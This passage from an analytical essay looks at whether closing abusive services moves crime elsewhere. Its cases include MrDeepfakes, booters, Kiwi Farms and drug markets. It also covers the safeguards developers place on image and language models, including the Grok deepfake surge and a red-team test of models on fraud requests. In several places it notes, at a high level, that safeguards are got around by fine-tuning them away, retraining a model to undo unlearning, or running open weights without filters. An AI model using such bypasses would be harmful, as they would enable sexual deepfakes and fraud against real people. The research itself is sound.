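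- Telep and colleagues (2014), in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits in large-scale geographic areas*, found 43 studies of larger areas and concluded that displacement was not common there either.

CREST Research reports quite different figures. Of 69 studies that tried to measure displacement, 38 (55%) found some, and of 33 that tried to measure diffusion, 30 (91%) found some. This is partly because the two sources counted differently. Guerette and Bowers counted individual checks, with an average of between five and six per study. If a study found displacement in one of six checks, they would count one positive and five negatives, but CREST Research would count one study with displacement. The 91% may overstate how common diffusion is, because researchers are probably more likely to look for it when crime has visibly fallen nearby.

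### Measuring how much crime moved

To go beyond counting studies, one has to compare the crime that moved with the crime prevented. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*, devised the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) for this purpose. It uses crime counts from a treated area (A), an area beside it where displaced crime might go (B) and a control area that the measure should not affect (C). With 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after it:

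WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Dividing by the crime count in C removes changes that were happening anyway. Suppose crime in A falls from 100 to 60, crime in B rises from 80 to 84, and crime in C stays at 200.

- The change in B/C is 84/200 − 80/200 = 0.02.
- The change in A/C is 60/200 − 100/200 = −0.20.
- The quotient is 0.02 ÷ −0.20 = −0.1.

The measure prevented 40 crimes in A, but four more occurred in B, so displacement offset a tenth of the gain (d = 0.1) and the net reduction was 36 crimes. A positive quotient indicates diffusion. A quotient between 0 and −1 means displacement cancelled part of the gain, and one below −1 means it exceeded the gain. Bowers and Johnson apply this reasoning only where crime fell in A, because otherwise there is no reduction to offset.

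The result depends heavily on the control, C. If crime in C had fallen 10%, from 200 to 180, we would have expected 90 crimes in A and 72 in B without the measure. The measure would then have prevented 30 crimes in A, but B would have had 12 more than expected, giving a quotient of −0.4. The net gain would be 18 crimes, half the earlier estimate, even though the counts for A and B are unchanged.

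The quotient also does not include a margin of error. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, recommends it for its simplicity but stresses that the results are only descriptive. An area with 80 crimes in one period could easily have ten more or ten fewer in the next by chance. If B had fallen to 76 instead of rising to 84, the first example would have shown diffusion. Cahill used the quotient on public housing redevelopments in Washington and Milwaukee, with rings of 1,000 and 2,000 feet around each site. The results consistently indicated diffusion in Washington but were mixed in Milwaukee.

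### What the studies could have missed

Nearly half of Guerette and Bowers's observations concerned whether crime moved to another place, and most research on that question examines the area immediately around the one where the measure was introduced. It is sensible to look there first, because offenders prefer familiar ground. But these studies can miss an offender who travels across town or changes method.

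Scattered displacement is especially hard to detect. The criminologist Ken Pease, whom Clarke and Weisburd quote, pointed out that if some burglars turn to robbery, some to cheque fraud and some to drug dealing, the increase in each could disappear into normal variation. Even total displacement would then be undetectable. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing accepts that its figures may understate displacement, because offenders can move to other jurisdictions or to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

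Displacement can also take time. In one British scheme, gates restricted access to the backs of houses, and burglars eventually began to enter more often from the front. A short study would have missed this change. Burglary in the area still fell substantially.

Interviews with offenders would help answer this question, but by 2014 only two displacement studies had used them. In one, David Weisburd and colleagues studied police action against street markets in drugs and prostitution in Jersey City, New Jersey. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance reports that crime did not move to nearby areas and that those areas benefited too. Some offenders said they did not move because other offenders controlled the alternative locations. Model-sharing sites have no obvious equivalent to this barrier.

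Finally, a count of crimes does not show whether the new ones are worse. Criminologists call displacement benign if the replacement crime does less harm and malign if it does more. Displacement from burglary to robbery is malign, because a robbery victim has to face the offender. A quotient of −0.1 would look like a success even if the four extra crimes were stabbings. CREST Research recommends comparing the harm prevented with the harm caused, but found that studies seldom reported this comparison.

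### Card fraud after chip-and-PIN

Payment card fraud is a well-documented case of displacement by method. Britain began adopting chip-and-PIN widely in 2004. The chip made cards harder to copy, and the PIN made stolen cards harder to use. But neither protected purchases made by internet, phone or post, and the cards kept a magnetic stripe that criminals could copy for use in countries without chip readers.

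Total card fraud fell by 13% to £439 million in 2005, although remote purchase fraud rose by 21%, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud says APACS*. King (2012), in *Chip-and-PIN*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, reports that total losses rose significantly in 2007 and 2008 as criminals moved to remote purchases and foreign shops, then fell from 2009. Whether an evaluation judged chip and PIN a success could therefore depend on whether it ended in 2005 or 2008. Finch (2011), in *Strategies of Adaptation and Diversification*, wrote that counterfeit card fraud had increased dramatically since the change to chip and PIN, but King's figures, which run to 2010, show it 63% below its 2004 level.

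Remote purchases accounted for 30% of fraud losses on British cards in 2004 and 62% by 2010. In 2025 they accounted for 71%, or £423.5 million of £594.9 million, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade association for British banks. Counterfeit cards accounted for £4.7 million, less than 1%. These shares exaggerate the displacement, because the remote share would have risen even if remote fraud had stayed the same while other kinds fell. People also began to shop online much more. *Remote Card Payment Fraud* (Hayashi, 2020) shows that remote payments grew from 31% to 37% of British card spending between 2015 and 2019, while fraud losses on them stayed at about 12p per £100 spent, so remote fraud grew no faster than remote spending in those years.

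The foreign losses are better evidence that criminals were responding to the chip. Fraud on British cards abroad rose after the change and began to fall in 2009, as other countries adopted chips. By 2010 none of the five countries with the highest losses was European. The United States, which still relied on magnetic stripes, accounted for 23% of foreign losses, up from 14% in 2005.

Nobody can calculate a displacement quotient for chip-and-PIN, because the whole UK adopted it at about the same time, leaving no control area. Fraud losses relative to spending give a rough idea of the overall effect. *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*, in The Global Treasurer, reports losses of 14p per £100 spent in 2004 and 12p in 2008, and UK Finance reports 5.7p for 2025. Displacement was therefore large, but even in 2008 it does not seem to have cancelled the whole gain. The results were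 less encouraging in France, where total losses rose slightly after the move to the new chip standard, as fraud shifted to remote and foreign purchases. France had less to gain, however, because all its bank cards had carried an older kind of chip since 1992.

Later controls on remote purchases contributed to the long-run fall. From the late 2000s, British and French retailers adopted 3-D Secure, which adds an identity check to online purchases. Hayashi credits it with helping to cut remote fraud at French merchants from 31 cents per €100 in 2015 to 20 cents in 2019. Criminals have adapted again by tricking customers into revealing the one-time passcodes that banks send them. In Britain, the average loss per case of remote purchase fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, but the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, so total losses hardly changed.

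## Does abuse move more easily online?

An online offender does not have to travel. The operator of a closed site can restore it from a backup at a new web address, perhaps with a host in a country whose police have other priorities. Users then only have to learn the new address. Removing an image from one site does not affect the copies people have already saved.

But a backup does not preserve everything people used the site for. Sellers of custom fakes need reputations so that buyers will trust them with their money. Beginners need advice, and Ding and colleagues identify providing it as a main function of the forums where people make deepfakes together. Men who want admiration for their fakes need an audience. Anyone who starts again elsewhere may have to rebuild all this, and casual visitors may not bother to follow.

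Studies of website closures provide the best evidence on which effect is stronger, because researchers can often count posts, visits or attacks week by week. These studies suggest that services return very quickly but only some of their users follow. Where researchers measured the abuse itself, it usually returned to its earlier level within months.

### The closure of MrDeepfakes

In 2017 journalists uncovered r/deepfakes, a Reddit forum with more than 90,000 subscribers about making videos that put celebrities' faces on pornographic performers. Reddit banned the forum. A week later, in 2018, a dedicated site called MrDeepfakes opened, and many of the forum's members moved there. The site let people upload and watch sexual deepfakes, trade custom ones and discuss how to make them.

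The deepfake porn site MrDeepfakes closed in May 2025, saying that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn its support. A week earlier, on 28 April, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to post sexual deepfakes without consent. CBS News reported in *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down* that it was unclear whether the two events were connected. Deepfake expert Henry Ajder told CBS News that the site's users would go elsewhere, but probably not to anywhere as big or prominent.

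*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined what happened on three other sites. Two are large pornography sites, which the researchers call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. The third is a 4chan board for "adult requests". Of 1,000 randomly sampled opening posts on that board, 86% were requests for a sexual fake, usually of a private individual such as a classmate, colleague or girlfriend.

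To estimate the effect of the two events, one needs to know how much people would have posted without them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used a method called synthetic control, which builds a stand-in from activity that the events should not have affected. For Website A, they took the site's other sections, such as those for webcam performers and YouTube personalities, and gave each a weight. They chose the weights so that the weighted average matched the deepfake section's weekly numbers as closely as possible before 28 April. If the match would have continued, any gap after that date is the effect of the events:

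Effect in a given week = actual posts − (w₁ × posts in section 1 + w₂ × posts in section 2 + …)

The weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) must add up to 1, and none can be negative. If the stand-in predicts 1,000 posts and users make 1,700, the estimated effect is 700 additional posts.

A gap might also open by chance. To check, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as if the events had been aimed at it, and ranked the sections by how much worse their stand-ins fitted after the events than before. If the deepfake section ranks first of 27, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037. The results cover the 23 weeks after the House vote:

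| Site and section | What they counted each week | Average gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
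| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

Some of these gaps are large. The gap of 737 in Website A's deepfake section is about half the section's average of roughly 1,500 posts a week over the whole study. The 4chan gap is about a third of the board's average, and the gap for Website B's AI-generated posts is a little over a tenth of their average. The other two Website B results are consistent with no effect.

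The p-values are coarse because they depend on the number of comparison sections. With only ten boards in the 4chan test, the lowest possible value is 0.1, so no result could have met the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper still marks the 4chan result as significant because it is the most extreme result the test allows.

### Displacement or growth?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved activity to other sites. The increases fit that conclusion, but there are several reasons to doubt that displacement explains most of them.

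The rise on Website A began in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepfakes closed. When the researchers moved the assumed start to 16 March, a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, the estimates hardly changed (763 posts and 103 contributors). The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one. Either is possible, but the closure is unlikely to have caused the early rise, because nobody had announced it by then.

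The increase also looks too large to have come mainly from MrDeepfakes users. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors over about seven years, or roughly 134 posts a week. Even if every contributor had moved to Website A and kept posting at that rate, they would account for less than a fifth of the 737 extra posts. MrDeepfakes may have been busier than average in its last year, and some people who had only watched there may have begun to post elsewhere, but these users probably still account for less than half of the increase.

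The growth of AI image-making itself could explain some of the increase in posts. About 72% of all the posts ever made in Website A's deepfake section date from the study period of roughly a year. Better image generators would do little to increase posting in the comparison sections, which contain mostly ordinary pornography, so comparing the sections cannot separate displaced users from new ones attracted by better tools. On Website B, the "AI-generated" tag was new, and some of its growth may have come from people using it for posts they would once have tagged as fakes or celebrities.

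The 4chan result may also partly reflect an outage. The whole site was down from 14 to 25 April, and the House voted three days after it returned. The comparison boards were down too, but people who had waited nearly two weeks to request a fake may have come back faster than people who browse other boards. The count of 3,294 extra posts also includes replies, so not all of them were requests.

The study also cannot separate the effect of the vote from that of the closure, which came only a week later. The President did not sign the Act until 19 May, so the vote only signalled that enforcement was coming.

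The study is therefore good evidence that the two events did not cause a visible fall in deepfake activity on three other large sites. It is weak evidence about how many people moved, because it did not follow individual users between sites. Its design also does not support its claims that the Act "caused" increases. It counted only people who post, so Ajder may have been right that losing the best-known site made the videos harder for casual viewers to find.

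### Services that sell denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month, often to teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Like nudify sites, booters let unskilled customers buy what used to take skill. Police have been closing booters for years, and researchers can count the attacks with decoy computers that booter operators mistake for machines they can exploit.

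*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) fitted a statistical model to weekly attack counts from June 2016 to April 2019. The model allowed for the upward trend and seasonal changes such as school holidays, then estimated how far attacks fell below the expected level. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to four datasets to study two later waves of seizures.

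| Date | Action | Change in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section | −30% | 13 weeks |
| April 2018 | Police seize the booter Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators | −21% | 3 weeks |
| December 2018 | The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests | −32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022 | The FBI seizes 49 addresses belonging to 48 booters | −20% to −40% | About 6 weeks |
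| May 2023 | US authorities seize 13 addresses belonging to 11 booters | No clear change | – |

These designs have no control group. Collier and colleagues also looked for periods when attacks were unusually low and then matched them to events, which makes a coincidental match more likely. Differences between countries support their findings, though. After Webstresser closed, attacks fell significantly in the United States and Germany but not in Russia. They more than doubled in the Netherlands, probably as revenge on the Dutch police who had led the operation. Vu and colleagues treat their estimate for December 2022 as an upper limit, because attacks often dip around Christmas anyway.

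Many of the booters themselves came back quickly. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that after the 2018 seizures, one booter moved to an address it had registered six months earlier and kept in reserve. Within three days, that address was among the million most popular on the web. Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May 2023 returned, and nine of those had already been seized in December. Operators had also begun to put their addresses out of reach by registering them with companies outside the United States. American companies had registered 88% of the addresses seized in December 2022 but only 69% of those seized in May 2023.

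Most customers did not follow the booters that returned at new addresses after the first wave of seizures. Those addresses received 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones had, which fits the idea that audiences are hard to move. But the total number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, so looking only at those sites would have made the operation seem more successful than it was. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters took over the customers or that people switched to other methods of attack. About a quarter of visitors to the seized sites tried more than one of them, so a sizeable minority already knew of an alternative.

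### Kiwi Farms and the Reddit bans

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members organise harassment, often of transgender and disabled people. In August 2022 one of its targets, a Canadian activist, began a campaign to persuade technology companies to stop serving it. Cloudflare, which protected the forum from denial-of-service attacks, stopped doing so on 3 September, and other companies followed over the next two months. The forum was completely offline for about a week in September and another in October.

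*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) compared activity before and after Cloudflare's decision, using the forum's complete public archive of about 10 million posts. By the end of 2022, posts, active users and web traffic had all fallen by about half. The users lost were mostly casual ones, about 87% of whom left. Among the most active 9% of members, who had written 80% of the posts, about half stayed.

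While the forum was down, many members moved to its Telegram channels, where the number of messages at times exceeded the forum's normal volume. They returned when the forum came back online. Activity on its main rival, Lolcow Farm, did not increase significantly, which suggests that members wanted their own community back rather than another harassment forum. The publicity also attracted nearly 1,500 new users, whose posts were more abusive than those of existing members for the first few weeks.

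The forum recovered largely because its owner kept working on it. He had the data, found new hosts, started his own hosting company and built a replacement for Cloudflare's protection. The campaigners lost interest within weeks. Activity returned to its earlier level some time after the study ended, although later disruptions pushed the forum mainly onto the dark web, which people can reach only with anonymising software. The researchers had no data on harassment outside the forum, so they could not tell whether its targets were safer when it was half its former size.

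Reddit can permanently remove a forum it hosts because the forum, unlike Kiwi Farms, does not control its own data. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a 2017 study of Reddit's 2015 bans, by Chandrasekharan and colleagues, as evidence that a ban can reduce activity and abuse on the platform that imposes it. That benefits the platform's other users but does not show what the banned members do elsewhere. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson describe two later cases. After Reddit banned r/incels in 2017, two independent forums appeared and grew rapidly. Users of another banned forum, r/The_Donald, posted less after moving to their own site, but their posts were more toxic, so some of the displacement was malign in the sense used for offline crime.

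### Drug markets and sex advertising

Drug markets on the dark web resemble ordinary shopping sites, with seller ratings and customer reviews. The FBI closed the first large one, Silk Road, in 2013, and police closed its successor a year later. Soska and Christin (2015) measured trade across these markets before and after both closures. Total sales rose after each closure, according to the summary of their results in *Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018). Soska and Christin estimated sales after the first closure at nearly half a million dollars a day, according to Security Affairs.

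A later study, *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019), used Bitcoin payments to follow users of 31 markets, 24 of which closed abruptly because police raided them or the owners ran off with the money. Total trade fell only temporarily. The users who moved were more active than those who did not, and they tended to choose the largest surviving market and the one that shared the most users with their old one.

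In 2017 police took advantage of this predictability in Operation Bayonet. Dutch police secretly took over a market called Hansa and ran it for 27 days, turning off the encryption on private messages so they could read customers' addresses. Meanwhile the FBI closed AlphaBay, the largest market, without announcing it, and many of its users fled to Hansa. On 20 July the police closed Hansa too and announced what they had done.

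Van Wegberg and Verburgh tried to trace the origins of all 220 sellers who joined the forum of another market, Dream Market, that July and August. Half came from AlphaBay alone, only 2% from Hansa alone, and 8% from both of these closed markets. The other 40% had no traceable history, and their numbers grew after the police announcement. Some were probably Hansa sellers who had abandoned their old names and the reputations that brought in customers. About a third of the sellers with a known past had changed their username, encryption key or both.

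This evidence is promising but limited. Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so we would expect fewer sellers from it anyway. The 40% may include real newcomers, and the study covers only two months. It shows that some sellers became more cautious, but not that they sold fewer drugs.

The American sex-advertising laws of 2018, known as FOSTA and SESTA, are a closer legal parallel to MrDeepfakes. Two large advertising sites closed two weeks after Congress passed them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that Zeng, Danaher and Smith (2022) found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, adverts and visits had increased significantly on offshore sites outside the reach of American law. Unlike most studies of closures, Zeng, Danaher and Smith (2022) examined harm beyond the websites, although arrest figures also depend on police effort.

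### Why some closures had longer effects

None of these closures ended the activity it targeted, so they are best compared by how long their effects lasted, which ranged from a few weeks to several months. Any explanation for the difference is tentative because there are so few cases.

The longest reduction in denial-of-service attacks came when HackForums closed its marketplace for booters (services that sell these attacks), where customers had found and compared sellers. A replacement forum gained only about 800 members before it closed in 2018, and booters scattered across chat channels that each promoted a single service. If one booter disappears, its customers can choose another from the same marketplace, but closing the marketplace makes every booter harder to find. Arrests of booter operators in the weeks before the closure may also have contributed to the reduction.

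How easily abuse moves also depends on whether the people who maintain a service are free to rebuild it. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson conclude that court orders against a forum's suppliers are unlikely to work well unless the authorities can also arrest or deter its key maintainers. Collier and colleagues see the people who manage booters' servers as a weak point, because the work is tedious and low in status. Some operators quit after the 2022 seizures, and one told users that the income was too risky. But an arrest can end a site without shrinking the market. The online drug trade grew after police arrested Silk Road's founder.

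Repeated closures may have less effect each time. The first wave of booter closures in 2022 drove out the less committed operators, and the second mostly hit operators who had already recovered once. Casual users left Kiwi Farms much more readily than core members did. Research on offline displacement would lead us to expect this pattern, which suggests that closures deter curious visitors more than determined abusers.

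The final difference is whether another service will do just as well. Kiwi Farms members waited for their own forum to return, while drug buyers went to the next large market. Users of MrDeepfakes were probably more like the drug buyers, because Websites A and B already had more contributors posting this kind of material than MrDeepfakes ever had, and many of the alternatives were free. A man who wants a stranger on 4chan to make him a fake has no reputation to lose and no payment to risk, so closing one request board would do little to hinder him if another were open. Someone who sells custom fakes would have more to rebuild, because they depend on repeat customers and reviews.

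## What can model developers prevent?

A developer can act before anyone builds a nudify site or opens a request board, and there are far fewer developers than sites. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes developers and model-sharing sites as the bottlenecks in the supply of tools for sexual deepfakes. But much of a developer's power to prevent abuse depends on keeping the model on its own computers, and a developer that has this power may not use it.

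### Controls from training to release

| Control | How it works | After an open release |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the training data | The developer removes sexual images, so the model learns little about making them. | It survives, but users can train the model on what it missed. |
| Adjust the trained model | The developer teaches the model to refuse, or suppresses an ability it has already learned ("unlearning"). | It partly survives. Further training can undo most current methods. |
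| Screen requests and results | Separate software checks what the user asks for and what the model produces. | It fails, because users can run the model without the software. |
| Verify and suspend users | The developer requires an account, keeps logs and bans abusers. | It fails, because users need no account. |
| Release in stages | A limited group uses the model first, and the developer fixes the problems that appear. | It helps only beforehand, because nobody can recall the files. |

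The developer of a closed model can combine all of these controls, so that one catches some of what another misses. Once the weights are public, only the first two still have any effect. The developer can also forbid sexual deepfakes in the licence, but it has no practical way to enforce this against someone using the model at home.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

In 2022 two companies released powerful image generators within four months of each other and made opposite choices. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April as a closed model. OpenAI said it had filtered sexual images out of the training data. It also blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, checked the generated images and made users register. Researchers later found that the safeguards let some sexual content through, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular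 people on a large scale.

In August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a filter for sexual images that users could turn off. The model was trained on images from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images that contained a good deal of pornography and some images of child sexual abuse. In September, another team released DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a model what a person looks like from three to five photographs. Early abuse had mostly targeted celebrities, but now anyone with a few pictures online could become a target. Versions of Stable Diffusion became the main tools for making sexual deepfakes.

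The contrast suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal, but it covers only two cases, and the companies differed in several ways. DALL-E 2 had filtered data, screening, accounts and closed weights, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these had the largest effect.

### Sexual video and Wan 2.x

Video generators reached a similar point about three years later. Kamachee and colleagues took the ten families of open-weight video models with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. They then counted search results for each family on three general and three sexual Reddit forums, on Civitai and on an archive of Civitai's models. Wan 2.x, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, had the largest share of sexual material in two of the three counts:

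| What they counted | Wan's share of sexual results | Wan's share of other results |
|---|---|---|
| Search results on Reddit | 40% | 16% |
| Models on Civitai and the archive | 62% | 41% |
| Videos on Civitai | 94% | 91% |

On Reddit, Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion came first with 46% of the sexual results, so it and Wan accounted for 86% between them.

These figures are good evidence that a few model families dominate, but weaker evidence that Wan attracts sexual use in particular. Wan's share of ordinary videos on Civitai was almost as high as the 94%, which suggests that it was simply the most popular model there.

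Search results are also a rough measure of use. A result on Reddit might be a video, a question or a complaint, and a search for a short word like "Wan" may pick up unrelated posts. The shares cover only ten model families and only sites where researchers could count results, which ruled out most of the 50 or more sites they explored. The most important limitation is that the count covers sexual material in general, much of which may show imaginary or consenting people. Kamachee and colleagues assume that the models popular for sexual material in general are also popular for material that shows real people without their consent. Wan also dominated the videos in the 4chan study by Cui and colleagues, which supports the assumption for that model.

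The developers of these ten model families published very little about preventing abuse. Alibaba's technical report has one sentence on filtering. Only the report on Nvidia's Cosmos describes testing for sexual content at any length, and none of the ten reports mentions unlearning or a staged release. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply. Some developers may have done more than they reported, or reported it in a language other than English.

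### Does filtering the data work?

Stability AI provided a partial test in November 2022, when it released Stable Diffusion 2.0. The weights were open again, but this time the company had filtered adult images out of the training data. Users complained that the model was poor at nudity. The company released a successor, SDXL, in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues infer from its heavy use for sexual content that Stability AI had resumed training on adult images.

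They counted the fine-tuned models on Civitai built from each version and reported the ratio of sexual models to others. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Version | Sexual models | Sexual models per 100 others | Other models (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 49 | 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (filtered) | 186 | 20 | 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 69 | 28,000 |

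The number of sexual models fell by more than 99% from 1.x to 2.x, but the number of other models fell by nearly as much, because hardly anyone built on 2.x. The ratio of sexual models to others is a fairer measure of the filter's effect, and it fell by about 60%. Other changes could explain part of that drop, since users also found 2.x worse at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. But the filter may be one reason people abandoned 2.x, in which case the ratio understates its effect.

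Total abuse matters more to the people in the images, and there is no sign that it fell. Version 1.x remained available and people kept using it. The filter seems to have blocked a large share of the abuse that would have used 2.x (a high b in the control-point formula), but most of those users could easily stay with the older model (a high d). If the company had filtered the first version, users would have had no older, unfiltered model from the same company to use instead.

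Research on text models suggests that the effects of filtering training data can be fairly durable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological weapons from a language model's training data, and the resulting model resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on that subject. Unlearning has been more fragile, although Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Abdalla and colleagues that helped image models withstand up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images. The two figures are not comparable because the models and tests differ. Both measure the work needed to restore an ability, but neither method makes that impossible, and once one person has done the work, they can share the result with everyone else.

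Alibaba's Wan model shows the risk of relying on a developer's word that it has filtered its training data. Alibaba reported that it scored all the training data for sexual content and filtered it, yet Wan became a leading tool for making sexual videos. Without more detail from Alibaba, outsiders can't tell whether the filter was weak or users trained the ability back in.

Filtering training data also works better against some abuses than others. A developer can leave out pornography or instructions for a weapon, but not whatever makes a model good at writing a persuasive email, because that is ordinary skill with language.

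### The Grok case

Grok is a closed model, so its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, could have used every control in the first table. Unlike most leading closed developers, xAI had chosen to let its video generator produce sexual material. In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that users needed only a picture and a few words to do this, and that some of the people pictured were children.

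Several groups tried to count the images:

- AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of those, 81% showed women, and 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger.
- The researcher Genevieve Oh found 7,751 sexualised images in a single hour on 8 January, according to an NBC News report that Kamachee and colleagues cite.
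- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, is the source of the largest figures. Vergnolle cites it for at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The total ran to millions of sexualised images, according to the OECD's *Apple Threatens Removal of Grok AI App Over Sexualized Deepfake Scandal* (2026), an AI-generated summary that also credits the centre.

These counts measure different things. "Minimal attire" includes a bikini, and the centre's report called the images "sexualized", a broader category than the legal one Vergnolle uses. But by any of these counts, the amount of abuse was enormous for a feature that had been in wide use for only days.

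On 9 January, X limited generating images through the Grok account to paying subscribers. A subscription adds some effort and makes a user easier to identify, but people could still make images for free in the separate Grok app and on its website. NBC News ran the headline "Grok will still make the images." IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X then announced Grok would stop undressing real people in places where that is illegal. X did not specify what Grok would do elsewhere.

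Apple also put pressure on the company that month. This became public only in April, when NBC News obtained a letter from Apple to three US senators. Apple had found that both the X and Grok apps broke its rules. After the first round of changes, it decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not, according to MacTech (2026). It rejected the Grok update and warned that it might remove the app. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple approved a second submission. Apple acted as a super-controller because it did not control individual images but could make xAI change what Grok would produce.

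The changes did not end the problem. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when the user said the people shown had not consented. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that an investigation in June found explicit deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's platform. Apple and Google were still offering the app on 3 December, according to *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026). All the counts above cover the surge itself, so they do not measure how much the January restrictions prevented.

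### What regulators and courts have done about Grok

Nearly a year later, neither of the main regulatory investigations has produced a decision. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened its case on 12 January and narrowed it in October to X's duties on illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from a service.

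Ofcom's case concerns X because British law treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other post. The case did not cover the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. The law therefore applied more easily to sharing the images than to creating them, although creation is the step a developer can best prevent.

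The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of users. A separate EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will achieve much if regulators do not enforce existing ones.

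The clearest US ruling so far concerns Minnesota's ban on nudify services, which took effect on 1 August. Companies can be fined $500,000 for each violation (TechSpot, *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, 2026). xAI sued, arguing that the law restricts free speech, and the federal Justice Department supported the company. Minnesota replied that the law is narrow (Deccan Chronicle, *Elon Musk's xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Ban*, 2026). In September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continues, a decision that does not settle whether the law is constitutional. The judge described the ban as "a direct response to the unique harms stemming from the new technology" (Klasfeld, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, 2026).

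A group of women are also suing xAI in California over sexual deepfakes that Grok made of them. A judge has allowed them to remain anonymous because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that xAI itself sued a man in July for using Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. Such a lawsuit may deter other users, but it comes after the harm has been done.

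### Fraud and cybercrime

The best test of developers' safeguards against fraud comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Mai and colleagues tested 14 language models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of a chief executive to trick an employee into paying. They asked 12 fixed questions in each of 1,674 conversations, for a total of 20,088 answers. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 6 on two scales. One scale measured whether the answer was ready to use in a crime, and the other whether it gave more information than a web search.

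On the first scale, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, meaning that the model refused or offered only generic information. Another 5.6% scored 4 or more, the level at which a criminal could use the material immediately. That share was 22.5% for the two open-weight models that someone had fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. One of these, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, scored highest on this scale. Neither a model's size nor its age predicted which models would help most.

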